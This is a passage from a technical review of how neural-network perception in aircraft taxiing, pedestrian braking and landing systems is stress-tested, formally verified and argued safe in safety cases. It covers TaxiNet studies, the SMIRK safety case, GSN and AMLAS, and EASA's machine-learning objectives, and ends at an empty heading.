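Plotting the results against each condition revealed several causes. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway near a point where another runway crossed and hid the markings. The effect of cloud was harder to explain. At 8 am the aircraft tracked the centreline much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it was the other way round.

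Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and was much fainter under cloud. They reran the clear-sky tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map highlighting the shadow, because it shows the shadow's effect on where the aircraft goes.

They also repeated the failed runs with the true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network's errors, not the controller, had caused the failures. They then retrained the network on new simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

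| Network | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with more images from the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last network did better at the intersection but still typically strayed several metres there, and it did worse than the other retrained networks along the rest of the runway. In a separate experiment, continuing to train the second network in the table with extra intersection images lowered its success rate from 82% to 73%. Correcting one failure can evidently cause others. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

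### Small disturbances in sequence

In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) studied a much smaller taxiing network, with 32 ReLUs and an input of 8 by 16 greyscale pixels. It did well in 400 ordinary simulations under four cloud conditions. After 20 seconds the aircraft was on average 0.29 m from the centreline, and never more than about 1 m.

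They then used AST to look for a sequence of image disturbances that would push the aircraft more than 10 m off. At each step, AST chose only the direction of the push and the largest change allowed to any pixel, and a verifier worked out which pattern of changes within that limit would move the steering command furthest in that direction. The search would have been impractical if AST had to choose all 128 pixel changes at every step.

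| Largest pixel change (share of full range) | Result |
|---|---|
| 2% | The aircraft stays within 5 m of the centreline |
| 2.8% | The search finds a way off the taxiway in 26 steps |
| 3.5% | A constant push fails, but a push to the right and then to the left succeeds |
| 4% | A constant push to the left succeeds in 11 steps |

When the search could choose from more disturbance sizes, it made the aircraft swing back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway. The simple steering loop above cannot do this because it has no heading and so cannot overshoot. For a real vehicle, errors timed to match its motion may be more damaging than random or constant ones.

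Random disturbances had much less effect. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns on each image, with changes of up to 3.5%, and the aircraft stayed within 5 m even when they applied the most effective one. This weakens their claim to have found the most likely failures, because their probability model is based only on the size of a disturbance. The failure also depends on a particular pattern that ordinary camera noise would almost never produce.

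The search did reveal that the network was most vulnerable when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. Julian and colleagues replayed the disturbances from different points along the taxiway, and the aircraft reached the edge only when it crossed in a gap. A worn or dirty dash might cause similar trouble without any deliberate disturbance, but they did not test that.

### A generated camera

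Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved that the same controller was safe from most starting positions. Since nobody can list every realistic runway image, they trained a second network, the generator, to produce an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that account for other variation, such as where the dashes fall. They then joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle.

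They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier found the range of steering angles the controller could choose, whatever image the generator drew. The equations of motion then gave every cell the aircraft could reach next:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here p is the distance from the centreline, θ the heading error, v the speed (5 m/s), L the distance between the front and back wheels (5 m), Δt the time step and φ the steering angle. Repeating the calculation showed that, from any position on the runway with a heading error under 10 degrees, all possible paths converge on a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds. The attempt to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway was inconclusive for starting positions near the edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn.

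The steering law, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, also lets engineers compare the effects of constant heading and position errors, which they can't do from the network alone. With distances in metres and angles in degrees, a constant heading error of 5 degrees cancels out only when the aircraft is 0.44 × 5/0.74, or about 3 m, to one side. One degree of heading bias is therefore as bad as 0.6 m of position bias.

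Julian and colleagues found image disturbances that made this controller leave the taxiway, while Katz and colleagues proved that it stays on. Both results can hold because the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which might not include the disturbed ones. The generator was trained on images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so the proof also doesn't cover intersections like the one where TaxiNet failed.

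To check the generator, Katz and colleagues measured how far each training image was from the nearest image it could produce. This exposed a serious fault in an alternative generator, which seemed to draw only the gaps between dashes. But the measure compares pixels, and even a small difference may change the steering. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists two other simplifications that made the proof possible: shrinking colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and replacing the original generator with a smaller network that imitates it.

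### Error rates in place of images

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling images at all. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images with known positions and counted how often it confused one range of positions or headings with another. The counts for heading give these probabilities:

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
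|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

They replaced the camera and network with these probabilities and added simple rules for the controller and the aircraft's movement. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate the chance that the aircraft ends up more than 8 m from the centreline or more than 35 degrees off its heading.

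The chance of failure in the first two steps can be calculated by hand from the published model. An aircraft that starts on the centreline and heads straight should continue straight, but it turns right 27% of the time and left 12% of the time. After turning right, it has a 3.7% chance of turning right again and passing the 35-degree limit, so the chance of failing this way within two steps is about 1%. The chance of failing by turning left twice is less than 1 in 100,000.

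The network's overall heading accuracy of 70% does not show that difference. TaxiNet often mistakes a straight heading for a left one, so the controller turns the aircraft right, into the position where TaxiNet is least likely to classify its heading correctly. Accuracy also falls with distance from the centreline, from 84% for aircraft near it to between 25% and 36% for those furthest out, so one error makes the next more likely.

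Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time guard, which rejects an image when the network's internal values match patterns linked to past errors. The system then takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. The guard accepted 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those rose to 76%. The calculated probability of failure fell, and the calculated probability of aborting was very small. But the model treats each new image as an independent try. Real aborts may be much more common, because a shadow that causes one rejection will probably still be there in the next image.

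The same assumption affects the main result. Because the model draws a new error at each step, it treats an error that lasts for hours as random noise. In the simple steering loop, it would then estimate the typical deviation as 0.33 m when the true value was 1 m.

Three of the same researchers later corrected part of this problem in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025), where they and their co-authors divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark sets. Heading accuracy was 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. In the dark, when the aircraft was centred and heading straight, TaxiNet classified it as pointing left more often than it classified it correctly. Watson and colleagues then calculated the probability of failure over two periods of 20 steps each, for an aircraft that almost always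 starts centred and straight.

| Lighting in the two periods | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled, as in the earlier analysis | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for an airport that operates only in good light and far too low for one that operates at night. Watson and colleagues warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the model has only 15 combinations of position and heading, but the difference between light and dark is large enough to be meaningful despite this limitation. Splitting the data helps only with conditions that someone has thought to separate, and the model still treats errors within each set as independent from step to step.

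### Newer work on driving and landing

Watson and colleagues found a similar contrast for a simulated model racing car that steers by laser measurements. Its worst-case probability of failure was 6.9% over four right turns and 33.8% over four left turns, so a single figure for the car would again be misleading.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, improved on the image generator that stands in for the camera. Theirs takes physical conditions such as lighting as inputs, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions instead of a range of numbers with no clear meaning. It reproduced simulated runway images more faithfully than the generator Katz and colleagues used, even with about a fifth as many parameters. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with it.

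Researchers verified a car that uses a camera to estimate its distance from a stationary obstacle and must brake in time. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Camera model and verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey images, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

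All but one of the cells that the earlier verifier left undecided turned out to be safe, so an undecided result was poor evidence of danger here. The network is also not always the cause of a failure. At the model's full braking of 7.9 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop, even if the network estimates distance perfectly. Rerunning the failed cells with the true distance in place of the network's estimate, as Fremont and colleagues did for TaxiNet, would separate failures caused by perception from those where the car started too close to stop in time.

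The colour result is for a simpler perception network than the one in the original benchmark. The original network had less than half the average distance error but was much harder to verify. In about 10 hours of computing, the verifier proved 10 cells safe for the original network and 120 for the simpler one. Choosing a network because it is easy to verify could therefore mean accepting larger errors.

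*LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents datasets for runway detection, describes several landing systems that connect a runway detector to guidance and control in simulation. It also describes formal robustness guarantees for networks that estimate an aircraft's pose, but these guarantees cover only perception. As the taxiing results show, they don't establish whether the aircraft lands safely.

### What each method assumes

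The methods differ mainly in which images they allow and how errors may follow one another.

| Study | Images | Errors over time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fremont and colleagues | Simulated, in varied light and weather | Persist as they do in the simulator | Failures and their causes |
| Julian and colleagues | Simulated, with small pixel changes | Chosen to do the most harm | A path to failure |
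| Katz and colleagues | Any the generator can draw | Any sequence | A proof for those images |
| Păsăreanu and colleagues | One recorded set, reduced to error rates | Independent at each step | A probability |
| Watson and colleagues | Separate bright and dark sets | Independent within each set | A probability for each lighting sequence |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Any the generator can draw in stated conditions | Any sequence | A proof for those images |

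It makes sense for engineers to start with varied simulations, which can reveal unexpected causes of failure such as the shadow. They can then make sure that the images or error rates used to prove safety or estimate the probability of failure reflect those causes. If they start with the proof instead, it may cover only runways without shadows.

### Choosing the output to measure

To find out how sensitive a taxiing system is to fog, an engineer must first decide which output to measure. Each row in this table requires its own validation and the validation in all the rows above it.

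| Output | What it can reveal | What engineers must validate |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel change needed to alter the estimate | Fragile images | That the disturbances resemble real ones |
| Error in the estimated position | Bias in a given condition | The true positions, and that the images are representative |
| Distance from the centreline | Whether the loop corrects errors or amplifies them | How long errors last, delays, and the aircraft's response to steering |
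| Hazard, such as leaving the runway | Whether a deviation could cause harm | Runway width, obstacles, and any backup or pilot action |

The choice of failure criterion can change the conclusion drawn from the same runs. Retraining TaxiNet on evenly spread conditions cut the share of runs that left the runway to a fifteenth of its earlier level, but the share that missed Boeing's 1.5 m requirement fell only from 45% to 17%. The limits also vary between studies. An aircraft 5 m from the centreline fails Boeing's requirement but is within the 8 m limit that Păsăreanu and colleagues used and the 10 m limit in the other two taxiing studies.

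The main measure should be the one in the safety requirement, which for taxiing is usually how far the aircraft strays from the centreline or whether it leaves the runway. Pixel changes and position errors are better for diagnosing why a run failed. If runway departures are too rare to count, the largest distance from the centreline in each run is a good substitute, because it shows how close the aircraft came to leaving the runway.

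Measuring the distance instead of the network's error makes the result depend on the simulator. All the taxiing studies that simulated the aircraft's motion used simulated images or simplified models. Julian and colleagues suggest checking theirs with a real aircraft. Engineers could record a real taxi run, recreate it in the simulator with the same position, light and weather, and compare the network's estimates moment by moment. Comparing estimates is better than comparing pixels because the controller acts on the estimates.

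The comparison should include both the average size of errors and how long they persist in the same direction. Engineers also need to give the real and simulated aircraft the same steering commands and compare their paths. A simulator with accurate images but the wrong steering delay could hide the kind of growing swing that Julian and colleagues found.

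## How do the results enter a safety argument?

A proof, a failure rate or a stress-test result supports only a narrow claim, such as that a car's braking command stays within a limit for certain inputs. A safety case has to connect claims like that to a much broader one, that the car is acceptably safe on certain roads. Engineers often draw the connection as a diagram so that others can check each step.

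### An argument for the braking network

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a popular notation for these diagrams. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy explains how lower claims support a higher one, and a solution refers to evidence. Context defines terms or limits the scope of a claim. An assumption is a statement that the argument's writers deliberately leave unsupported, and a justification gives their reason for choosing a claim or strategy.

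Suppose a search has found 100 unsafe commands from the braking network, all with x1 above 0.9. This suggests disconnecting the network whenever x1 exceeds 0.9. The search can't rule out exceptions, but interval propagation can: with x1 at most 0.9, the command can reach the 3.9 m/s² limit but never exceed it. The argument might look like this:

| Element | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The network never sends the brakes a command above 3.9 m/s² |
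| Context for Goal 1 | In the ODD, x1 runs from 0 to 0.9, and x2 and x3 from 0 to 1 |
| Strategy | Argue separately about inputs inside and outside the ODD |
| Goal 2, supporting Goal 1 | Inside the ODD, every command is at most 3.9 m/s² |
| Solution for Goal 2 | Interval calculation |
| Goal 3, supporting Goal 1 | Outside the ODD, a monitor disconnects the network before a command reaches the brakes |
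| Solution for Goal 3 | Test results for the monitor |
| Assumption for Goal 3 | The monitor and the network receive the same value of x1 |

The standard notes that writing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and recommends that reviewers argue against it. This argument has several weaknesses.

**Does the monitor measure x1 correctly?** If the monitor reads the same number that enters the network, Goal 1 holds even when the sensor is faulty, because the proof is about that number. But a faulty sensor could let the car leave its ODD unnoticed. Suppose x1 is the closing speed divided by 40 m/s, and the sensor reads 10% low. At a true closing speed of 39 m/s, the monitor reads 0.88 and does nothing, while the network brakes for a lower speed than the real one.

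A second sensor could catch this fault, but the assumption would no longer hold. If the two sensors can differ by 0.02, the monitor may read 0.9 while the network receives 0.92 and commands 3.92 m/s². Lowering the monitor's threshold to 0.88 solves that problem. The threshold has to fall by another 0.02 if the car's chip rounds the weight of 3 to 3.02, and by a further 0.01 if x1 can rise by that much before the monitor reacts. Together, the three reductions bring the threshold to 0.85.

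When the monitor trips, it disconnects automatic braking at closing speeds above 36 m/s, when a crash would do the most harm. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that stops a train when the main computer gives an unsafe command, because the stopped train is then a hazard to other trains. In the braking argument, Goal 1 would be true even of a car with no brakes, so the argument needs a higher goal, that the braking function as a whole is acceptably safe, and a further claim below it about what the car does once the network is disconnected.

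**What does the restriction cost?** If all signal values are equally likely, the monitor disconnects the network on a tenth of all readings to prevent a command that occurs once in 54,000. That is 5,400 disconnections for each unsafe command. Other restrictions guarantee the same limit with much less interference:

| Restriction | Share of readings affected |
|---|---|
| x1 at most 0.9 | 1 in 10 |
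| x2 at most 29/30 | 1 in 30 |
| x2 + x3 at most 59/30 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Reduce any command above 3.9 m/s² to 3.9 | 1 in 54,000 |

The last option, a cap on the command, is clearly the best here because it never lowers a command by more than 0.1 m/s² and leaves the brakes working. It works only because this failure is recognisable from the output alone. A cap could not correct a command that is too weak or a detector that misses a pedestrian.

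### The stages of AMLAS

GSN is a way of writing an argument down, but engineers also need to know what evidence to collect and when. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a process for this, with reusable argument patterns. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian braking system and describes the six stages of the process, which together produce 34 items of evidence. The right-hand column below shows where each kind of test or sensitivity result naturally fits.

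| AMLAS stage | What engineers do | Results they can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Decide what the network must contribute to the system's safety | Closed-loop tests of how much error the system tolerates |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that contribution into measurable requirements | Sobol indices and designed stress tests, to find conditions that need their own limit |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Failures sorted by condition, to find gaps |
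| 4. Learning | Train the network and test it on internal test data | Gradients, saliency maps and comparisons of retrained copies |
| 5. Verification | Test on data that had no influence on training, or prove properties | Stress tests and formal proofs |
| 6. Deployment | Put the network into the system and test it in the ODD | Adaptive stress testing, failure rates and closed-loop simulation |

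According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern the model's performance and robustness. A Sobol index measures neither, so it is more useful for deciding what to require and what data to collect than for showing that a network meets a requirement.

### What a finding can change

AMLAS is iterative, so a bad result at one stage can send engineers back to an earlier one. They have several possible responses.

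| What changes | When this makes sense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A test reveals a kind of harm that nobody listed | The braking monitor leaves a fast car without automatic brakes |
| Requirement | The limit is wrong or missing | A perfectly accurate stress prediction could violate Airbus's 5% stability limit |
| Training data | The network does badly in conditions that are rare in its data | TaxiNet loses the centreline where runways cross |
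| ODD | The system is still useful without the difficult condition | An aircraft uses TaxiNet only in good light |
| Run-time monitor | Software can recognise the problem in time to act | The car caps its braking command |
| Stated residual risk | Further improvement is impractical, and whoever is responsible accepts the remaining risk | A pedestrian steps out too close for any car to stop |

Formal verification can contribute to two of these. In *Verification of the learned model*, Grese and Pasareanu suggest retraining a network on the counterexamples a verifier finds, and using the regions where a verifier has proved the network's behaviour as a run-time guard, so that the system relies less on the network for inputs outside those regions.

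Most of these changes make some earlier evidence out of date. After retraining, engineers have to repeat the proofs and tests. Narrowing the ODD is less disruptive, because a proof for a larger set of inputs also covers a smaller one, but engineers still have to recalculate the failure rate for the new mix of conditions. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report on aircraft, also calls for evidence that the network still performs as required after it is converted into the onboard software. The report lists relevant kinds of evidence but does not specify how much is enough.

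### SMIRK, a published safety case

SMIRK is an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. It exists only in a driving simulator, and Borg and colleagues insist that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They published the software, the data and the complete safety case for its pedestrian detector.

When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the image resembles the training data. Its main part is an autoencoder, a second network that compresses the image by about 97% and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK doesn't brake.

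SMIRK has a safety cage because the hazard analysis found that the system might miss a pedestrian or brake hard for something harmless. Borg and colleagues call the second danger ghost braking. A driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK has missed, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.

The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately limited to a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The simulator supplied eight human figures. Developers trained the detector on three and used two for their own tests. The other three, a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker, appeared only in the verification data. Engineers who had not helped develop the network led the verification, which used 208,884 images.

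| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians detected within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% or 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that the detector with the cage meets every requirement. The first row understates its performance because the total includes images without a pedestrian. The detector found the pedestrian in 98% of the images that contained one.

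The limit in the last row doesn't match the written requirement. The requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail, but the results use a limit of 3%. The detector with the cage fails on 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the two figures may be a mistake, but an assessor would need to know which limit the team set before the test.

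The safety cage also has a large cost that the averages hide. Within 80 m it removed 307 false detections but added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 m of the car. The results for the three figures show where the extra misses came from:

| Missed images, out of about 67,600 for each figure | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Road worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

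Borg and colleagues call the child the most troublesome case, but nearly all the child's misses were more than 80 m away, beyond the required range. Within 50 m, the system did far worse at detecting the road worker. Subtracting the other two figures' misses from the total leaves at least 2,591 misses of the road worker at that distance. Each figure appeared in the same set of scenarios, so the road worker was in about 29,000 of the images taken within 50 m, and the system missed him in about 9% of them. That rate is above the 7% limit, though the limit applies to all pedestrians together.

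The development data included no road workers, so the cage may well have rejected this one because of his clothes. In the IIHS night-time track tests, a Honda CR-V did not slow for a mannequin in reflective clothing, so this weakness deserves attention even in a simulated system. Also, once SMIRK rejects an object, it treats that object as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so one wrong rejection could prevent braking altogether.

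Tests of the whole system did not reveal this problem. Borg and colleagues used pairwise testing to choose 25 pedestrian scenarios from 2,430 combinations and 13 scenarios with simple shapes (such as cones) from 324 combinations. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK never braked for a shape, and in the 25 original pedestrian scenarios it always began braking at the first opportunity. Only four of those 25 scenarios involved the road worker, which is too few to rule out a fault that affects 9% of close images.

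In two of the 25 scenarios, the car still hit the pedestrian. In one of them, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, so without braking they would have collided in about a second. Both scenarios met the safety requirement because it covers when SMIRK starts to brake, not whether the car stops in time. A safety case for a real car would have to list such collisions as residual risk and explain why they are acceptable.

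Borg and colleagues acknowledge that simulated data particularly limits the value of their negative examples, which were simple shapes instead of animals or road signs, and that the simulator's catalogue has no girls or female road workers. Their system tests followed a systematic grid, and they suggest adding automated searches for weaknesses. Their detailed reporting is still valuable to assessors, who can see the road worker's results only because they reported each group separately.

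### From proofs to a failure rate

SMIRK's requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that the figure was workable, but it has no direct link to how often a car would hit someone. The framework by Zhao and colleagues instead starts with the goal that the network is sufficiently safe, and the main claim supporting that goal is that the probability of failure is under a required value.

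Conservative Bayesian inference requires some initial confidence in a bound on the failure probability. Zhao and colleagues show how to get this confidence from proofs around individual inputs. If a verifier proves that the network gives the right answer throughout certain regions, the network can fail only outside them. The probability that an input in real use falls outside these regions is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability.

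In the braking network, for example, the command is provably safe whenever x1 is at most 0.9, so if all inputs are equally likely, the failure probability is at most 1 in 10. The command is also provably safe whenever x2 or x3 is at most 29/30. The inputs that meet none of these three conditions make up 1/10 × 1/30 × 1/30 = 1/9,000 of the total, so the failure probability is at most 1 in 9,000. This bound is six times the true rate of 1 in 54,000, but calculating it required no tests.

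The bound is only as reliable as its assumptions. For example, the verifier might have a bug, or two similar inputs in one region might need different answers. Assessors have to allow for these possibilities when they choose their initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues also propose monitoring the system in use to check that the assumptions still hold. They suggest restricting its operation at first and relaxing the restrictions as evidence builds up.

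For a network with hundreds of inputs, the proved regions would cover almost none of the input space, so the bound could be close to 100% and therefore useless. Zhao and colleagues present no case study, so it is unclear how well their framework would work for a camera network like SMIRK's. The framework is a better way to state what the evidence must show than a borrowed accuracy target, but at present it is practical mainly for small networks.

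### Reused tests, unlisted conditions and shared simulators

A safety argument that looks complete can still fail because its evidence is weaker than it seems. One common cause is reusing tests. Suppose a network fails 20 of 1,000 test scenarios, developers add those 20 to the training data, and the retrained network passes all 1,000. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 0.3%. But if retraining fixed only those 20 scenarios, the network will still fail about 2% of new ones.

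AMLAS requires verification data that has had no influence on training. The data stops meeting this requirement once developers use the results to guide further training. SMIRK's data contains only one road worker, so if developers retrained SMIRK on images of that worker, they would need images of a different one to test it.

Testing on new scenarios isn't enough if developers can retry until a version passes. A network that fails in 1% of situations has a 37% chance of passing all 100 new scenarios in a test. If developers retrain it five times without improving it and test each version on 100 new scenarios, the chance that at least one version passes is 90%. The safety case should therefore report every attempt, including the failures.

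Another weakness is that tests can cover only the conditions someone has listed. The GSN standard gives "All credible hazards have been identified" as an example of an assumption, and much of a safety case may depend on it. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, argue that highly automated systems often work in an open context, an environment too varied for anyone to specify the right behaviour in every situation. Conditions can also change after the design is finished. They warn that the resulting gaps between intended and specified behaviour can make a safety case a poor guide to the system's actual safety.

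SMIRK's developers took their list of pedestrians from the simulator's catalogue, so their tests could include someone in a wheelchair or pushing a pram only if the catalogue did. Accident records and reports from drivers would be a better source for a real car. Engineers can also ask people who did not write the safety argument to look for missing conditions, and can record unfamiliar events once the system is in service. These steps do not make the list complete, but they give engineers a reason to update it.

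Separate pieces of evidence can also share a hidden weakness. Suppose assessors have three sets of simulation results, and each alone would make them 80% confident in a claim. If the reasons for doubt were independent, all three would be wrong only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time, and confidence would rise to 99.2%. But if the 20% doubt is about whether the simulator they all used is realistic, all three are right or wrong together, and confidence stays at 80%.

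SMIRK's training data, verification data and system tests all came from one simulator. Consistent results within that simulator are good evidence that the software works there as designed, but they are no evidence that simulated pedestrians look like real ones. A few hundred photographs of real pedestrians would do more to resolve that doubt than another 200,000 simulated images.

### Sensitivity analysis of the argument

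Engineers can apply sensitivity analysis to the safety case itself. They give each item of evidence a level of confidence, calculate the confidence in the top claim, then change one item and see how far the result moves. Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to combine the numbers. When any one item could support a claim alone, they use

confidence = 1 − (1 − k) × (1 − x₁v₁) × (1 − x₂v₂) × ...

Here each x is the confidence in an item of evidence, each v is how strongly that item, if correct, would support the claim, and k is any confidence in the claim that doesn't depend on the evidence.

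Their example is an algorithm with test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident in the tests but think that testing gives the claim only 17% support, because no finite number of tests can cover everything. The proof would establish the claim if correct, but no expert has fully reviewed it, so they are only 50% confident in it. With k = 0, confidence in the claim is 1 − 0.847 × 0.5, or about 58%. Raising confidence in the tests to 100% would add less than one percentage point, while raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the total to about 92%, so further work should go into reviewing the proof.

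When a claim needs all its supporting claims, a simple formula for confidence in it multiplies the confidences in those supporting claims. Suppose engineers are 99% confident in the braking network's interval proof, 90% in its monitor and 60% in what the car does after a disconnection. Their confidence in the braking function is then 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 53%. Further verification of the network would add little, since even a perfect proof would raise this to only 54%, while raising confidence in the last item to 90% would bring it to 80%.

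Changing one item at a time misses shared causes, as it does with a network's inputs. Suppose the monitor and the car's behaviour after a disconnection were both tested with the same speed sensor, which turns out to be badly calibrated. If this cuts confidence in each to 30%, total confidence falls to 9%, whereas weakening only one would leave it at 18% or 27%.

Hobbs and colleagues had encountered a real example of this problem, in which a team discovered after issuing a safety case that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. They propose labelling each item of evidence with the people and equipment that produced it, so that software can find all the items affected by a fault and lower the confidence in them together.

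One study tested a program on an invented but realistic safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 items of evidence. The program flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report less than three hours after receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports, and casting doubt on all her approvals reduced confidence in the top claim by about 68%. An ordinary analysis that weakened one report at a time would not have revealed how much the top claim depended on her approvals.

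Hobbs and colleagues recognise that the individual confidence figures are largely guesswork, so they use them as starting points and look at relative changes. That is reasonable for finding weak points, but quoting the resulting confidence in the top claim as a measured probability of safety would be a mistake. A reviewer can also defeat the check on hasty approvals by waiting two days to approve a report they haven't read.

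## What do standards and regulators require?

The maker of an aircraft or a medical device usually has to convince a regulator that it is safe. As of October 2026, none of the main regimes for aircraft, road vehicles and medical devices sets a numerical limit on how sensitive a neural network may be. Regulators expect developers to show that a network can handle its intended operating conditions, but mostly let them propose how stable it must be.

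Much of this material is guidance or standards rather than law. Guidance describes the evidence a regulator expects, and a standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory.

### EASA's objectives for aircraft

In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA set out detailed provisions as part of learning assurance, its term for the evidence that developers handled a network's data, training and testing properly. In the table, the trained model is the network after training, and the inference model is the version adapted to run on the aircraft's hardware.

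| Objective | EASA's wording | Evidence EASA anticipates |
|---|---|---|
| LM-11 | "provide an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms" | Effects of changed training data, labelling errors and random starting weights |
| LM-12 | "the stability of the trained model, covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD" | Tests with disturbances such as sensor noise, including edge and corner cases |
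| LM-13 | "the robustness of the trained model in adverse conditions" | Tests in snow or fog, with inputs unlike the training data, and with adversarial inputs |
| IMP-09 | "the stability of the inference model" | As for LM-12 |
| IMP-10 | "the robustness of the inference model in adverse conditions" | As for LM-13, without the adversarial inputs |
| DM-08 | "confirm the appropriateness of the defined ODD and of the data sets" | Test data that cover the whole ODD |
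| LM-16 | "confirm that the trained model verification activities are complete" | Performance results "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters" |

None of these objectives mentions sensitivity by name or gives a tolerance. LM-12 comes closest to limiting sensitivity, because it requires applicants to decide how much the output may change when a sensor is noisy. LM-11 addresses the problem D'Amour and colleagues found: retrained copies of a network can have equal test scores and still respond differently to stress.

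EASA also wants applicants to check that conversion to the aircraft's hardware has not changed the network's properties. It expects this to need specific methods, such as formal methods. The check could catch rounding errors like the one that takes the braking network's command over its limit.

The "all pairs" standard in LM-16 is fairly modest for combined conditions. If an ODD has ten parameters, each divided into ten ranges, a few hundred well-chosen tests could cover every pair of ranges from different parameters, while covering every combination of all ten parameters would take ten billion tests.

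Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, as it did for the braking network. The edge and corner cases in LM-12 and LM-13 would probably include the missing test, which sets all three signals to their highest values, but only because that failure lies in an obvious corner.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) interprets DM-08 and LM-16 more strictly, as requiring evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps. It acknowledges that this evidence becomes very difficult to provide with many parameters. The strict reading has some support for stability, since EASA asks for coverage of the whole ODD, but LM-16 mentions only pairs for performance.

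EASA expects test cases for both LM-12 and LM-13. For LM-13, it calls formal methods promising but, at the time of writing, limited to "local evaluations". *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite set of tests can show that a network is correct for every input. The argument about finite tests is sound, but EASA does not demand proof for either objective.

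The concept paper "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but EASA may refer to it in individual certification projects, so an applicant could have to address these objectives well before they become general rules.

### What MLEAP found

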